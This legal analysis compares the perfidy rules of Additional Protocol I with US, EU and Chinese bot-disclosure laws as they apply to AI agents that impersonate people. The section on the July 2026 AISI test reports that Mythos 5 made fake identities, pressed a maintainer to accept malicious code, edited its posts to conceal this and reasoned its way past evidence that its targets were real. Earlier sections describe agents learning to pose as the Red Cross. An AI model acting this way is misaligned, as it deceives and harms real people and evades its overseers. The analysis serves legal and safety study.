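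Under functional reliance, operators who knew about the instruction and used the disguise to get close enough to kill would commit perfidy. On Price's reading, they would not, unless the robot also deceived a person. Henderson and colleagues propose that broadly human-shaped ground robots should wear a distinctive emblem, such as the uniform of the force that deploys them, because unmarked ones would endanger civilians.

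Requiring a human belief would also give armies a reason to keep an officer involved in decisions to hold fire, because they would then keep the protection of the perfidy rule. This favours Price's reading for anyone who wants people to stay in control. But the requirement would also give attackers a legal reason to direct their deceptions at defences without such an officer, where a successful trick is easiest to repeat.

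Under functional reliance, investigators would have to prove which label the defending system gave the convoy and whether that label stopped it from firing. The system's records could show this more precisely than anyone could reconstruct a dead soldier's beliefs, but the defending army writes the software and keeps the records. Price warns that designers might make their systems describe every decision in legal terms, so that a log would list the sender's "civilian, non-combatant status" as the reason for accepting an update. Investigators would have to check that the label had controlled the weapon, for instance by running the same signals through the system again.

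## How do the rules apply to deceptive AI agents in cyber operations?

An AI agent that has to hide on a computer network will nearly always look like a civilian, because military data travels over the same cables, servers and software as everyone else's. Networks offer few of the deliberate differences in appearance that usually let a checkpoint guard tell an army lorry from an ambulance.

### Camouflage where everything is civilian

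On land, soldiers may blend into a civilian background but may not pose as civilians. A sniper may paint his jacket to match a brick wall, but he may not dress as a shopper to approach a patrol and open fire. Price argues that this distinction breaks down in a computer network, where the whole background is man-made and most of it is civilian. Hostile code that resembles the civilian code around it is both camouflaged and disguised as civilian. Price cites an estimate that about 98 per cent of US government communications, including classified ones, cross networks that civilians own and operate.

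Armies must normally keep their forces apart from civilians as far as they feasibly can. Price concludes that this duty barely applies to cyber weapons, because there is no feasible way to mark them and still use them. A defender who spots such a weapon can block and copy it. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, may have taken a team of experts almost a year to build, but a blogger posted a guide to making one within weeks of its discovery.

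The drafting of Article 37 partly supports Price. The ICRC's draft listed disguising combatants in civilian clothing as an example of perfidy. States replaced this with feigning civilian status, because the original wording might have led to the punishment of fighters entitled to prisoner-of-war status. The final text therefore concerns the belief that a disguise creates, and code that looks like an accounting program creates no belief until someone looks at it.

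But Price wrote in 2020 about malware that mostly did not communicate with people, whereas an AI agent can hold a conversation. If an agent e-mails a hospital administrator while posing as an engineer from the firm that services the scanners, the administrator forms a belief about who is writing. Price's argument about camouflage does not cover that e-mail, and Price accepts that deceiving a person in this way can be perfidy if the other conditions are met.

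Attackers already use AI during operations. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting hostile AI agents, describe Russian malware found in Ukraine in June 2025 that got its commands from a language model while running. They also describe a campaign later that year in which a group that the AI company Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used AI agents for 80 to 90 per cent of the work of attacking about thirty organisations. They expect hostile agents to hide among the legitimate AI tools that companies now run on their own networks.

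### The e-mail that offers surrender

The clearest example of perfidy by computer is a false offer of surrender sent by e-mail, which requires no hacking. In this example, which Price takes from the Tallinn Manual, the e-mail names a place and a date some days ahead so that the senders can ambush the troops who come to accept.

This meets every condition of Article 37. The e-mail invites trust concerning an obligation under IHL to spare people who surrender, the senders meant to betray that trust from the start, and soldiers die. The delay of several days does not matter, since the troops were on that road only because of the message. A looser connection would not be enough. If the e-mail merely convinced the enemy commander that his sector would stay quiet, he might move a battalion elsewhere and lose soldiers to shellfire on the way. The lie would have contributed to those deaths, but the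 shelling would not have depended on anyone's restraint towards a surrendering enemy.

An AI agent could write the e-mails, posing as a major who does not exist, answering the enemy's questions for three days and agreeing on a time and a road for the surrender. Inventing the major is a lawful ruse, but the false offer to surrender makes the ambush perfidious. If the unit really did surrender, the agent could lawfully have arranged it under the same false identity.

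The enemy might also have an AI assistant that reads the messages and dispatches the troops without asking an officer. The Tallinn experts' disagreement about deceived machines probably makes no difference here, because troops sent to accept a surrender have to know why they are going. They therefore hold the false belief themselves when they walk into the open.

The law is less clear if scouts discover the ambush and nobody is hurt. Read strictly, Article 37 does not apply, but Price notes that the ICRC's 1987 commentary includes attempted and unsuccessful acts in the ban. The Tallinn experts disagreed about this. Most of them agreed with the United States that customary law does not forbid the ambush if the attackers only take prisoners. Article 38's ban on misusing the white flag does not cover these cases either, because the deception was by e-mail.

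### Honeypots, borrowed addresses and invented colleagues

Most cyber deceptions are easier to classify than the false surrender. The table assumes that an AI agent carries out each deception for a state at war, on its operators' instructions.

| What the AI agent does | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| Runs a fake military network that wastes the attackers' time | Ruse |
| Sends data under the enemy's own addresses or passwords | Ruse |
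| Poses as a clerk in the enemy's defence ministry and copies files | Spying, which IHL permits |
| Poses as a civilian software supplier and copies files | Spying, which IHL permits |
| Displays a red cross on a military server | Breach of Article 38 |
| Writes from an address that appears to belong to the ICRC | Disputed under Article 38 |
| Offers a false surrender so that troops can kill whoever accepts it | Breach of Article 37 |

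The fake network in the first row is a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to attract and study attackers. In a worked example from CCDCOE, the decoy has several layers. Each time enemy operators break into one, they find another convincing system behind it, and the distraction keeps them from defending against real attacks. CCDCOE classes this as a ruse because the fake systems looked military, so the enemy could have attacked them lawfully if they had been real. The same reasoning applies to the wooden tank. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to fund honeypots designed for AI attackers, partly because defenders know little about how hostile agents behave outside tests.

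A honeypot that looked like a hospital would work poorly because attackers who obey the law would leave it alone. Its only military use would be to hide something behind it, which is when the emblem rule would become relevant.

Spoofing means sending false identifying data so that a system or person takes the sender for someone else. Using the enemy's own codes is lawful, just as using his passwords is. Using a civilian company's address looks more like feigning civilian status, but Article 37 does not apply if the attackers only steal information. If the spoofed address deceives only a machine and someone dies, the answer depends on whether deceiving a machine can count as perfidy, and the Tallinn experts disagreed about that.

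False staff identities also often fall outside Article 37 because the trust they invite does not concern legal protection from attack. Suppose an agent poses as a technician at a civilian software firm and persuades an administrator at an air-defence headquarters to reset a password. The attackers then switch off a radar, and their aircraft kill its crew. The agent pretended to be a civilian, and the operators intended the deaths. But the administrator reset the password because he thought the technician worked for his army's supplier, not because he thought the law protected the technician from attack.

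The answer changes if the agent poses as an ICRC delegate arranging a visit to prisoners of war, which the camp has a legal duty to allow. If attackers posing as the delegates then shoot the guards who let them in, the killing is perfidy because it exploits an obligation under IHL.

Messages can also get soldiers killed by fooling civilians. In another CCDCOE example, attackers take over an ICRC aid app called "e-Red Cross" and announce that supplies will be handed out beside the only bridge over a river. Thousands of people come, which stops the enemy from getting reinforcements across, and its troops on the far side die. CCDCOE concludes that this is not perfidy, because the message deceived civilians and not the adversary. The operation arguably breaks the rules on protective signs, since IHL protects the words "Red Cross" as well as the symbol. Article 51 of AP I seems to fit the wrong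 done to the crowd better, since it forbids using civilians to impede military operations.

### A defence agent that learns to pose as the Red Cross

In all these cases somebody chose the disguise. In a Lieber Institute article of December 2025, Kwik and Wiese imagined a defence agent that learns by trial and error to pass its network off as the ICRC's, without anyone choosing that disguise for it. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a system repeats the actions that score well against a goal, such as the fewest successful attacks.

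The agent could learn to disguise a military network as the ICRC's in a few ordinary steps. Besides records of past attacks, it may have access to web pages that describe the ICRC's status as "protection". Setting up decoys that resemble someone else's systems is already a normal defensive technique. If presenting the military network as the ICRC's lowers the number of attacks, the training will reward it. Kwik and Wiese add that this depends on a law-abiding opponent. Against an enemy who bombs hospitals, the disguise would score no better than any other, so the training would not favor it.

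Article 37 would almost never cover such a disguise, because no person meant to betray anyone and hiding a network from attack does not kill, injure or capture anyone. Article 38 requires neither intent to betray nor death, injury or capture. Kwik and Wiese quote a commentary by Bothe and his co-authors, under which any improper use of the protected symbols is a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". In their initial assessment, Kwik and Wiese therefore treat the operators' failure to foresee the disguise as legally irrelevant.

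That conclusion is strongest for the red cross. For other protective signs, including the flag of truce and the emblem that marks cultural property, Article 38 forbids only "deliberate" misuse. If the same agent discovered that attackers also avoid museums and put the cultural emblem on its network, a state could argue that nobody had misused the emblem deliberately. That defence would no longer hold once someone at headquarters read the logs and learned what the agent was doing.

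Even for the red cross emblem, the lack of an intent requirement affects only the state's responsibility. It would not make an officer a war criminal for switching on a defence system with no idea what it would learn.

Kwik and Wiese treat other disguises more leniently. An agent that makes a military network look like a civilian one is probably acting lawfully if it only defends, because the ban on feigning civilian status mainly concerns killing, injuring and capturing. Disguising the network as the enemy's is lawful on the view that using enemy insignia is banned only during attacks, but it is unlawful under the wider wording of Article 39.

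Kwik and Wiese's main remedy is to add training in which people specify the names, signs and addresses that the agent may never imitate, leaving it free to invent other decoys. They concede that combining this with the agent's other training is technically difficult, because an agent on a large network has a huge number of possible actions. The list would also cover only the identities that people thought to include, so an agent that cannot pose as the ICRC might try a small medical charity instead. Kwik and Wiese also propose that protected organisations adopt digital emblems that are hard to forge.

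### Is an address an emblem?

The emblem rule is strict about intent but unclear about what it covers. Its drafters had painted crosses and cloth flags in mind. A fake website that displays a red cross is an easy case. Kwik and Wiese list harder ones: a domain name, an IP address, or a file's metadata. A defence agent could use any of these to pass for the ICRC without showing a red cross.

The Tallinn experts disagreed about an e-mail that falsely appears to come from an "@icrc.org" address. Some thought the rule applies only if the sender uses the protected sign itself. Others thought a false claim to come from the ICRC was enough.

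CCDCOE describes a similar dispute about enemy emblems. On the narrow reading, emblems are concrete visual objects such as flags and uniforms. This reading gives soldiers a clear rule and explains why they may use captured passwords. The broad reading also includes electronic symbols on a user's screen, because they too show who is who.

The broad reading suits an ICRC e-mail address better, because the recipient sees the address and trusts it much as they would trust an emblem. CCDCOE's point about the app also supports this reading, but more strongly for a domain that contains the protected words "Red Cross" than for "icrc.org", which contains only initials. It would be odd for the law to treat the two domains differently when people trust both for the same reason. Price, who opposes extending perfidy to machines, would settle this by widening the emblem rule to cover any apparently authoritative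 indication of protected status, such as the ICRC's domain.

A numerical address is harder to include because people rarely see one, yet it may be the only thing an attacking AI system checks before deciding whether to leave a network alone. Kwik and Wiese think it does not matter under Article 38 whether the misuse deceives a person or a machine, since the misuse is itself the violation. If they are right, the only remaining question is whether the address counts as a sign. If the rule covered only what appears on a screen, the defence agent could avoid a breach by deceiving only machines.

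### Outside armed conflict

This law doesn't apply to most cyber operations because they have nothing to do with a war. IHL begins to apply between states when one uses armed force against another, however briefly. According to CCDCOE, cyber operations alone could cross that threshold if their effects resemble those of ordinary weapons, but it is unsettled whether merely disrupting a country's computers is enough. Each operation must also be connected with the conflict, so a criminal who poses as a nurse to steal hospital records commits no perfidy, even in a country at war.

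One operation can fall on both sides of the line. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a spying group whose methods and targets pointed to the Russian state. The group used fake software updates and a platform that imitated government organisations and other bodies its victims would trust. AI workflows set up the sites, sent the messages and watched for successful break-ins, while the human operator mostly refined the instructions. The group targeted more than twenty organisations, many of them Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic bodies, but it also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

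The group used much the same deceptions against all its targets, but IHL does not treat every case the same way. Its operation against the Ukrainian military was wartime spying, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the false identities led directly to anyone's death. IHL therefore does not forbid it, although Ukraine may still prosecute the spies. The North African theft has no evident connection with the war, so IHL does not apply to it. Spying on a European ministry about its aid to Ukraine is harder to classify, because it concerns the war but the ministry's country is not fighting in it.

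Domestic criminal law covers all three, and its tests are very different. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation in order to gain money or property or cause someone else to lose it. The liar does not have to claim any special status, and the offence is complete even if the victim sees through the lie. The Act also covers false statements submitted to a machine, "with or without human intervention", the point that divided the Tallinn experts. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorised access to computers, whether the intruder guessed a password or talked someone into revealing it.

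These laws are broader than Article 37 in almost every respect, but they too depend on a person's state of mind. Fraud requires dishonesty, and an intruder must know that the access is unauthorised. The laws are therefore hard to apply when an AI agent invents its own deception, as with the defence agent that discovers the red cross.

### The fake accounts of July 2026

That difficulty has already arisen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was measuring how well several models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had left the models' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine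 of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from the attempt.

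AISI says that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so, and that in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task could not be solved within its proper limits. These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. However, they do not fully explain it, because the agent behaved this way even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

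The rule against perfidy would not have covered the fake accounts even if the test had been part of a war. The maintainer was a civilian and not an adversary, the danger was to software, and the invented users did not rely on legal protection. They exploited the assumption that several accounts supporting a change belong to several people.

Criminal law fits the conduct better, since malicious code in a shared project can give access to other people's computers. But a model cannot be charged with a crime, and AISI's staff learned of the activity from a security alert, so a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who had the necessary knowledge while the agent was working.

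The agent's own reasoning is an unreliable substitute. Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To test how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, added facts to the progress summary the model was working from, showing that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a harmless simulation. With sixteen such additions, it kept attacking in every sample, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

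The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because the model's bad arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was artificial, though many human programmers keep such files. They admit they know little about the training that might have caused this. If the legal test were whether the agent "believed" its victims were real, the answer would depend on whether investigators looked at its actions, its reasoning or its replies to questions.

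Several models behaved this way. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four of the other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer, and two never did. Anthropic's newer models were among the best, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in its reasoning the model usually described the results it was getting as fabricated.

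*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) treats the episode partly as an alignment failure, meaning that the model did not reliably respect the limits it was given. It also says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

GitHub's terms of service were the rules that applied most easily to the agent. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions had violated them. It removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users the agent had contacted, without having to establish what the model believed or find a guilty employee. In that respect the terms worked more like Article 38 than Article 37. But enforcement depended on somebody noticing the violations, and AISI alerted GitHub only after its own security team had investigated an unusual flow of data out of the test.

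## What do bot-disclosure laws require, and how do they differ from the perfidy rule?

GitHub could remove the fake accounts because everyone who uses the site accepts its terms. Elsewhere, bot-disclosure laws are the closest thing to a general rule against machines passing for human. The United States, the European Union and China now have several, which mostly protect customers, voters and people who talk to chatbots for company. The oldest American law closely resembles Article 37 in structure. The newer laws omit most of the features the two share, above all the requirement of intent to deceive.

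### A false identity for a sale or a vote

California passed its bot law in 2018. When it took effect on 1 July 2019, California became the first American state to make bots reveal what they are for certain commercial and political purposes, according to Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. The central provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California if three conditions are all met:

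1. the person using the bot intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity;
2. the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication;
3. the aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The California law works much like the perfidy rule, but it covers deception with a different goal. Someone breaks it by passing a bot off as human to deceive a person about the content of its messages, in order to win a sale or a vote. Disguise alone violates neither rule. Suppose a shop's bot calls itself Megan and accurately tells customers that a pair of boots costs $90 and is in stock. The shop wants customers to think Megan is a woman, but it is not deceiving them about the boots. On a literal reading of the law, the shop has done nothing unlawful, much as a spy in civilian clothes does not commit perfidy by collecting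 information.

The second condition is harder to apply when the false identity is itself the message. Suppose a bot posts that it is a nurse in Fresno and is voting against a ballot measure on hospitals. Its claims about the measure may all be accurate, but readers pay attention because they think a nurse wrote them. The section does not define "content". If the invented nurse counts only as part of the bot's identity, the law does not cover a very common kind of fake grassroots campaign. It seems more sensible to treat a claim about the speaker's job as content, since it is a statement of fact that the bot makes to persuade.

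Unlike Article 37, the California law does not require an injury. A person who uses a bot with the necessary intent breaks the law when the bot sends the message, even if the customer isn't fooled and buys nothing. Corn wants the law of war to treat attempted perfidy similarly.

The other big difference is that disclosure is a complete defence under the California law. A bot that clearly announces itself and then lies about the boots does not break that law, though it may break others. Article 37 has no equivalent defence, as the openly driverless vehicle at the checkpoint showed, because it concerns whether the listener must hold fire rather than who is speaking.

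The law also leaves out most of the impersonations that have caused alarm, because it forbids only deception aimed at a sale or a vote. The Russian dating profiles were meant to obtain a brigade's coordinates, and the fake accounts of July 2026 were meant to get a maintainer to approve code. A parent who sends money to a cloned voice is not buying anything, and a telephone call probably falls outside the law because the law defines a bot as "an automated online account." All or substantially all of the account's actions or posts must come from something other than a person, so an account on which a human writes half the posts is not a bot.

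The law binds a much wider range of people. According to a California Assembly analysis, "person" includes companies, governments and government agencies. A state that used bots to sway Californian voters therefore appears to fall within the definition, though whether it could be sued is a separate question. Online platforms are exempt as service providers, according to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019).

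Section 17941 sets no fine, and the law gives deceived customers no right to sue under it. According to Mondaq, regulators and plaintiffs may try to bring claims under California's unfair competition law instead. Two legislators proposed amending the bot law through the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), but the bill stopped in committee in August 2025.

### Companion chatbots

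A law that depends on intent is a poor fit for companion chatbots, which people talk to over weeks or months for friendship, romance or support. The company may have no wish to deceive anyone and nothing in particular to sell during the conversation, but a user may still come to believe they are talking to a person.

The disclosure duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, does not depend on what the company intended. If a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. The operator is whoever makes the platform available to users in California. Most of the bill's duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

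This law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial, whereas the perfidy rule bans a kind of lie. The duty applies whenever the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, even if it never claimed to be and nobody has been harmed. The law firm Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to judge what would mislead a reasonable person, and suggests that companies may want to be cautious because users can sue. A cautious company would label every companion chatbot, which costs little.

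An operator can break the duty without hurting anyone, but only someone injured by the violation can bring a claim. That person can recover the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers that form no lasting relationship with the user. These exceptions depend on what the system is for and what it can talk about. Article 37 has no list of exempt products, because whether it applies depends on what a particular deception was meant to achieve.

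The original text gave children more protection than adults. An operator that knew a user was a minor had to say that the user was talking to AI, whether or not anyone would be misled, and repeat the reminder at least every three hours. In September 2026 California replaced those provisions with a much longer law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also give notices that the chatbot is AI and repeat them during long conversations. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each affected child if a violation is negligent and up to $15,000 if it is intentional, so intent matters again, but only to the size of the penalty.

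SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in the rules protecting minors. California bills normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and SB 1119 sets no other date for deleting the old provisions on minors, but the replacement duties begin six months later. In between, operators would apparently have to give children only the general notice they must give everyone.

### Customer service

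AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, covers much of the customer service that SB 243 leaves out. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), sets no start date for these duties, so they take effect on the usual date of 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the same date.

The law applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not represent that a customer service chatbot is human, regardless of their intent, whether a reasonable person would be misled, or whether a sale is involved. They must also give a disclosure if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled". The June version of the bill, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), set a slightly higher threshold, requiring that the person "would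 be misled". The business must give the disclosure in the medium the chatbot uses, so a voice system must give it aloud.

If Megan's shop were large enough, this law would require it to disclose that she is a chatbot, even though everything she said about the boots was true. It is less clear whether using a woman's name and photograph also counts as "representing" that she is human, but the disclosure duty makes that question less important.

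The law's main purpose differs from that of the perfidy rule. It also requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer who asks for a person within 15 minutes, or to arrange an appointment within one business day. A telephone workers' union sponsored the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee summed up public feeling about chatbots as "everybody hates them". The trade group InternetWorks objected that one set of rules would not suit every service. Much of the argument was about whether customers can reach someone able to help, which matters even to a customer who knows the voice is artificial.

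Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If every misled customer counts separately, the total could become large, but if a whole deployment counts as one violation, the penalty would be very small for a business of this size. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, billing and related matters. Consumer reporting agencies, business-to-business lines, and telephone and water services that comply with the state regulator's rules are also exempt.

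### Twelve states and one common duty

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws on companion bots passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington will take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear and conspicuous disclosure that the user is communicating with AI.

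The laws differ on when a provider must give the notice and to whom. Some require it at the start of a conversation, while others require it to be repeated or always visible. Most of the laws cover only bots with human-like features that sustain a relationship, but five states' laws cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Hawaii's law is the only one without an exception for business chatbots and other narrow uses.

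Washington goes furthest in banning false claims to be human, because providers there must prevent a chatbot from expressly representing itself as human to any user. Several other states impose that duty only for minors. Washington's rule could cause problems for fiction, since someone writing a crime story with a chatbot may want the suspect to insist that he is human. A disclosure rule allows this as long as the required notice appears, but a ban on the claim itself might not, unless regulators decide that a line of dialogue is not a representation.

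The provisions on professional titles come closest to the logic of Article 37 because they identify a particular status that people rely on and forbid false claims to it. Tobey and colleagues report that several of the states forbid providers to let a bot represent itself as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends the restriction to other licensed professions, including attorneys and dietitians. People share their medical history with a therapist because they expect a licensed therapist to be trained and bound by professional duties. Being human is not enough to earn that trust, just as it is not enough to oblige a soldier to hold fire. The rules apply even when a chatbot discloses that it is AI.

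### The European rule and agents that act for someone

The European Union has gone furthest in applying a disclosure duty to AI agents. Under Article 50(1) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act also binds providers outside the Union if people in the Union use the system's output, apart from some unforeseeable or unauthorised uses.

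The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July, interpret this duty to mean that an agent that makes bookings, negotiates contracts or handles correspondence must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. Under the guidelines, a provider that cannot tell beforehand whether an agent will interact with people must build and instruct it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The duty does not cover an agent that exchanges data only with other machines and produces no output intended for a person.

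The requirement to name the person behind the agent addresses a deception that other disclosure laws miss, in which an agent admits to being AI but lies about whom it acts for. However, Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The requirement to name the person comes from the Commission's non-binding interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the duty more narrowly.

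One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough to satisfy the duty. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or saying only that it "uses LLMs". The European Commission expects periodic reminders where the risk is greater, for instance with children, financial advice or AI companions. Providers must also ensure the system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that they are likely to be confused.

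This duty to answer truthfully is the part of the European rule closest to a ban on betrayal. Someone who asks "Are you a real person?" is deciding how far to trust the reply. A false answer exploits a direct request for the truth, which makes it worse than a chatty manner that the listener misreads. But the duty applies whatever the provider wanted to gain from the lie.

Intent does not matter under Article 50(1), and the guidelines make the provider responsible for keeping people informed throughout the system's life. This partly solves a problem that Article 37 leaves open, where an agent learns to disguise itself by trial and error without anyone intending it. If a sales agent learns that customers buy more when it poses as a human called Megan, the provider cannot defend itself by saying that it never taught the agent to do so, though its lack of intent may still reduce the fine.

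Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $5,000 for a first violation under AB 1609. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. EU institutions can be fined at most €750,000. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rule can complain to the authorities.

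### When a machine may stay silent

The duty does not apply if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt" for an average member of the likely audience. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. Under the guidelines, the exception covers coding tools that only professional developers can use and characters in a single-player game where no other person could take part. It does not cover help-desk chatbots whose replies might seem human, or a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. Providers can rarely rely on it if children or other vulnerable people are likely to be in the audience.

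The duty to disclose does not cover AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, provided there are safeguards for other people's rights. The guidelines give an AI undercover agent as an example and extend the exception to other public authorities with legal authorisation. The exception does not cover services that the public uses to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes statements from victims must identify itself.

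Article 37 contains no such exception for a good cause. A commander who feigns surrender to kill a notorious war criminal still commits perfidy. The difference makes sense because an undercover agent deceives a suspect to gather evidence, which is closer to spying than to perfidy. The comparison with perfidy would be much stronger if the police could also pose as paramedics to shoot suspects, since wounded people might then stop calling ambulances.

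The Act also excludes systems that researchers build and use solely for scientific work. The guidelines' example is an experiment on whether people can distinguish a spoken AI system from a human, which would not work if the system had to disclose that it was AI.

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems to the extent that they serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The disclosure duty in Article 50(1) therefore does not apply in most situations that Article 37 covers. For example, if an army uses an AI system to impersonate an officer and send a gun battery down the wrong road, the Act does not require anyone to disclose that the officer is artificial.

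### China's rule on human-like services

China's current rule resembles the American companion-bot laws more than the European Act. Five agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures took effect on 15 July.

China's measures cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by simulating a person's character, way of thinking and communication style. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report, explains that the measures do not cover customer service, work assistants, education or research if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Providers must take effective steps to tell users that they are interacting with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider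 must remind them again prominently, for example with a pop-up window.

Like SB 243, the Chinese measures impose a duty to inform that does not depend on intent to deceive or on harm. But they also regulate the relationship between users and the AI. Providers may not make it their goal to replace a user's social life, control their psychology or draw them into addiction, and their systems may not produce content that damages users' real relationships. Telling users every hour that they are talking to a machine would not excuse a provider that did any of these things.

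ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable the customised human-like agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps shortly before the measures took effect (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). Adding a notice would have been easy, so the companies were probably more worried about the rules on dependence and emotional manipulation. However, we cannot tell from the timing alone which part of the measures led to the decision.

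### A uniform for machines

The rule in IHL that resembles the newer disclosure duties is combatants' duty to distinguish themselves from civilians, not the ban on perfidy. That duty applies whatever combatants intend the enemy to believe. A notice that reads "I am an AI system" works much like a uniform. It lets other people know what they are dealing with before they decide how to behave, and its absence can be a violation even if nobody has lied.

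Disclosure laws are both broader and weaker than a perfidy rule would be. They are broader because they treat harmless and harmful disguises alike. Suppose a bank's security team builds an AI system that answers phishing e-mails as an invented clerk, to waste the criminals' time. In war this would be a lawful ruse, like a honeypot. Under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, read literally, the system should identify itself, because it is interacting directly with a person who does not realise it is an AI. The exception for fighting crime would help only if a law authorised the bank's decoy. Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I avoids this problem by expressly allowing ruses.

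Bot-disclosure laws are weaker than the perfidy rule because a notice satisfies most of them. An investment bot can admit that it is artificial in its first message, then spend a month winning a pensioner's trust and recommend a worthless fund. Consumer and fraud law would forbid the recommendation, but the disclosure duty would not. The rules on false professional titles and the Commission's requirement that agents name the person behind them are partial exceptions, because both concern what the bot claims after it has admitted to being AI.

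Bot-disclosure laws are also of limited use when a scammer clones a daughter's voice to beg a parent for money. The lie that matters is "I am your daughter", and legislators have mostly dealt with such lies separately. California's SB 1111, signed in 2026, extends the state's rules on false impersonation to some uses of realistic digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). The European Act requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes, and the European Commission counts any activity that regularly brings economic benefit as professional. A habitual fraudster would therefore have to label the cloned voice, but would obviously ignore the requirement.

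Article 37 must constrain the same kind of opponent, since it governs enemies who are trying to kill each other. Disclosure laws work mainly on companies that want to stay in business, have money to lose and can change a product's design. How authorities could detect violations by anyone else is a separate enforcement problem.

| | Article 37 of AP I | California bot law (2018) | SB 243 | AB 1609 | AI Act, Article 50(1) |
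|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Parties to a war between states, and their forces | Anyone using a bot to reach people in California, including governments; platforms exempt as service providers | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people |
| **What falsehood counts** | That someone has protection under IHL | That a bot is human, used to deceive about the message | Any impression of humanity that would mislead a reasonable person | Any claim that the chatbot is human, or an impression likely to mislead | Leaving people unaware that they are dealing with AI |
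| **Intent** | To betray the adversary's confidence | To mislead and deceive, for a sale or a vote | None | None | None |
| **Harm required** | Death, injury or capture | None | None for a violation; an injury to sue | None | None |
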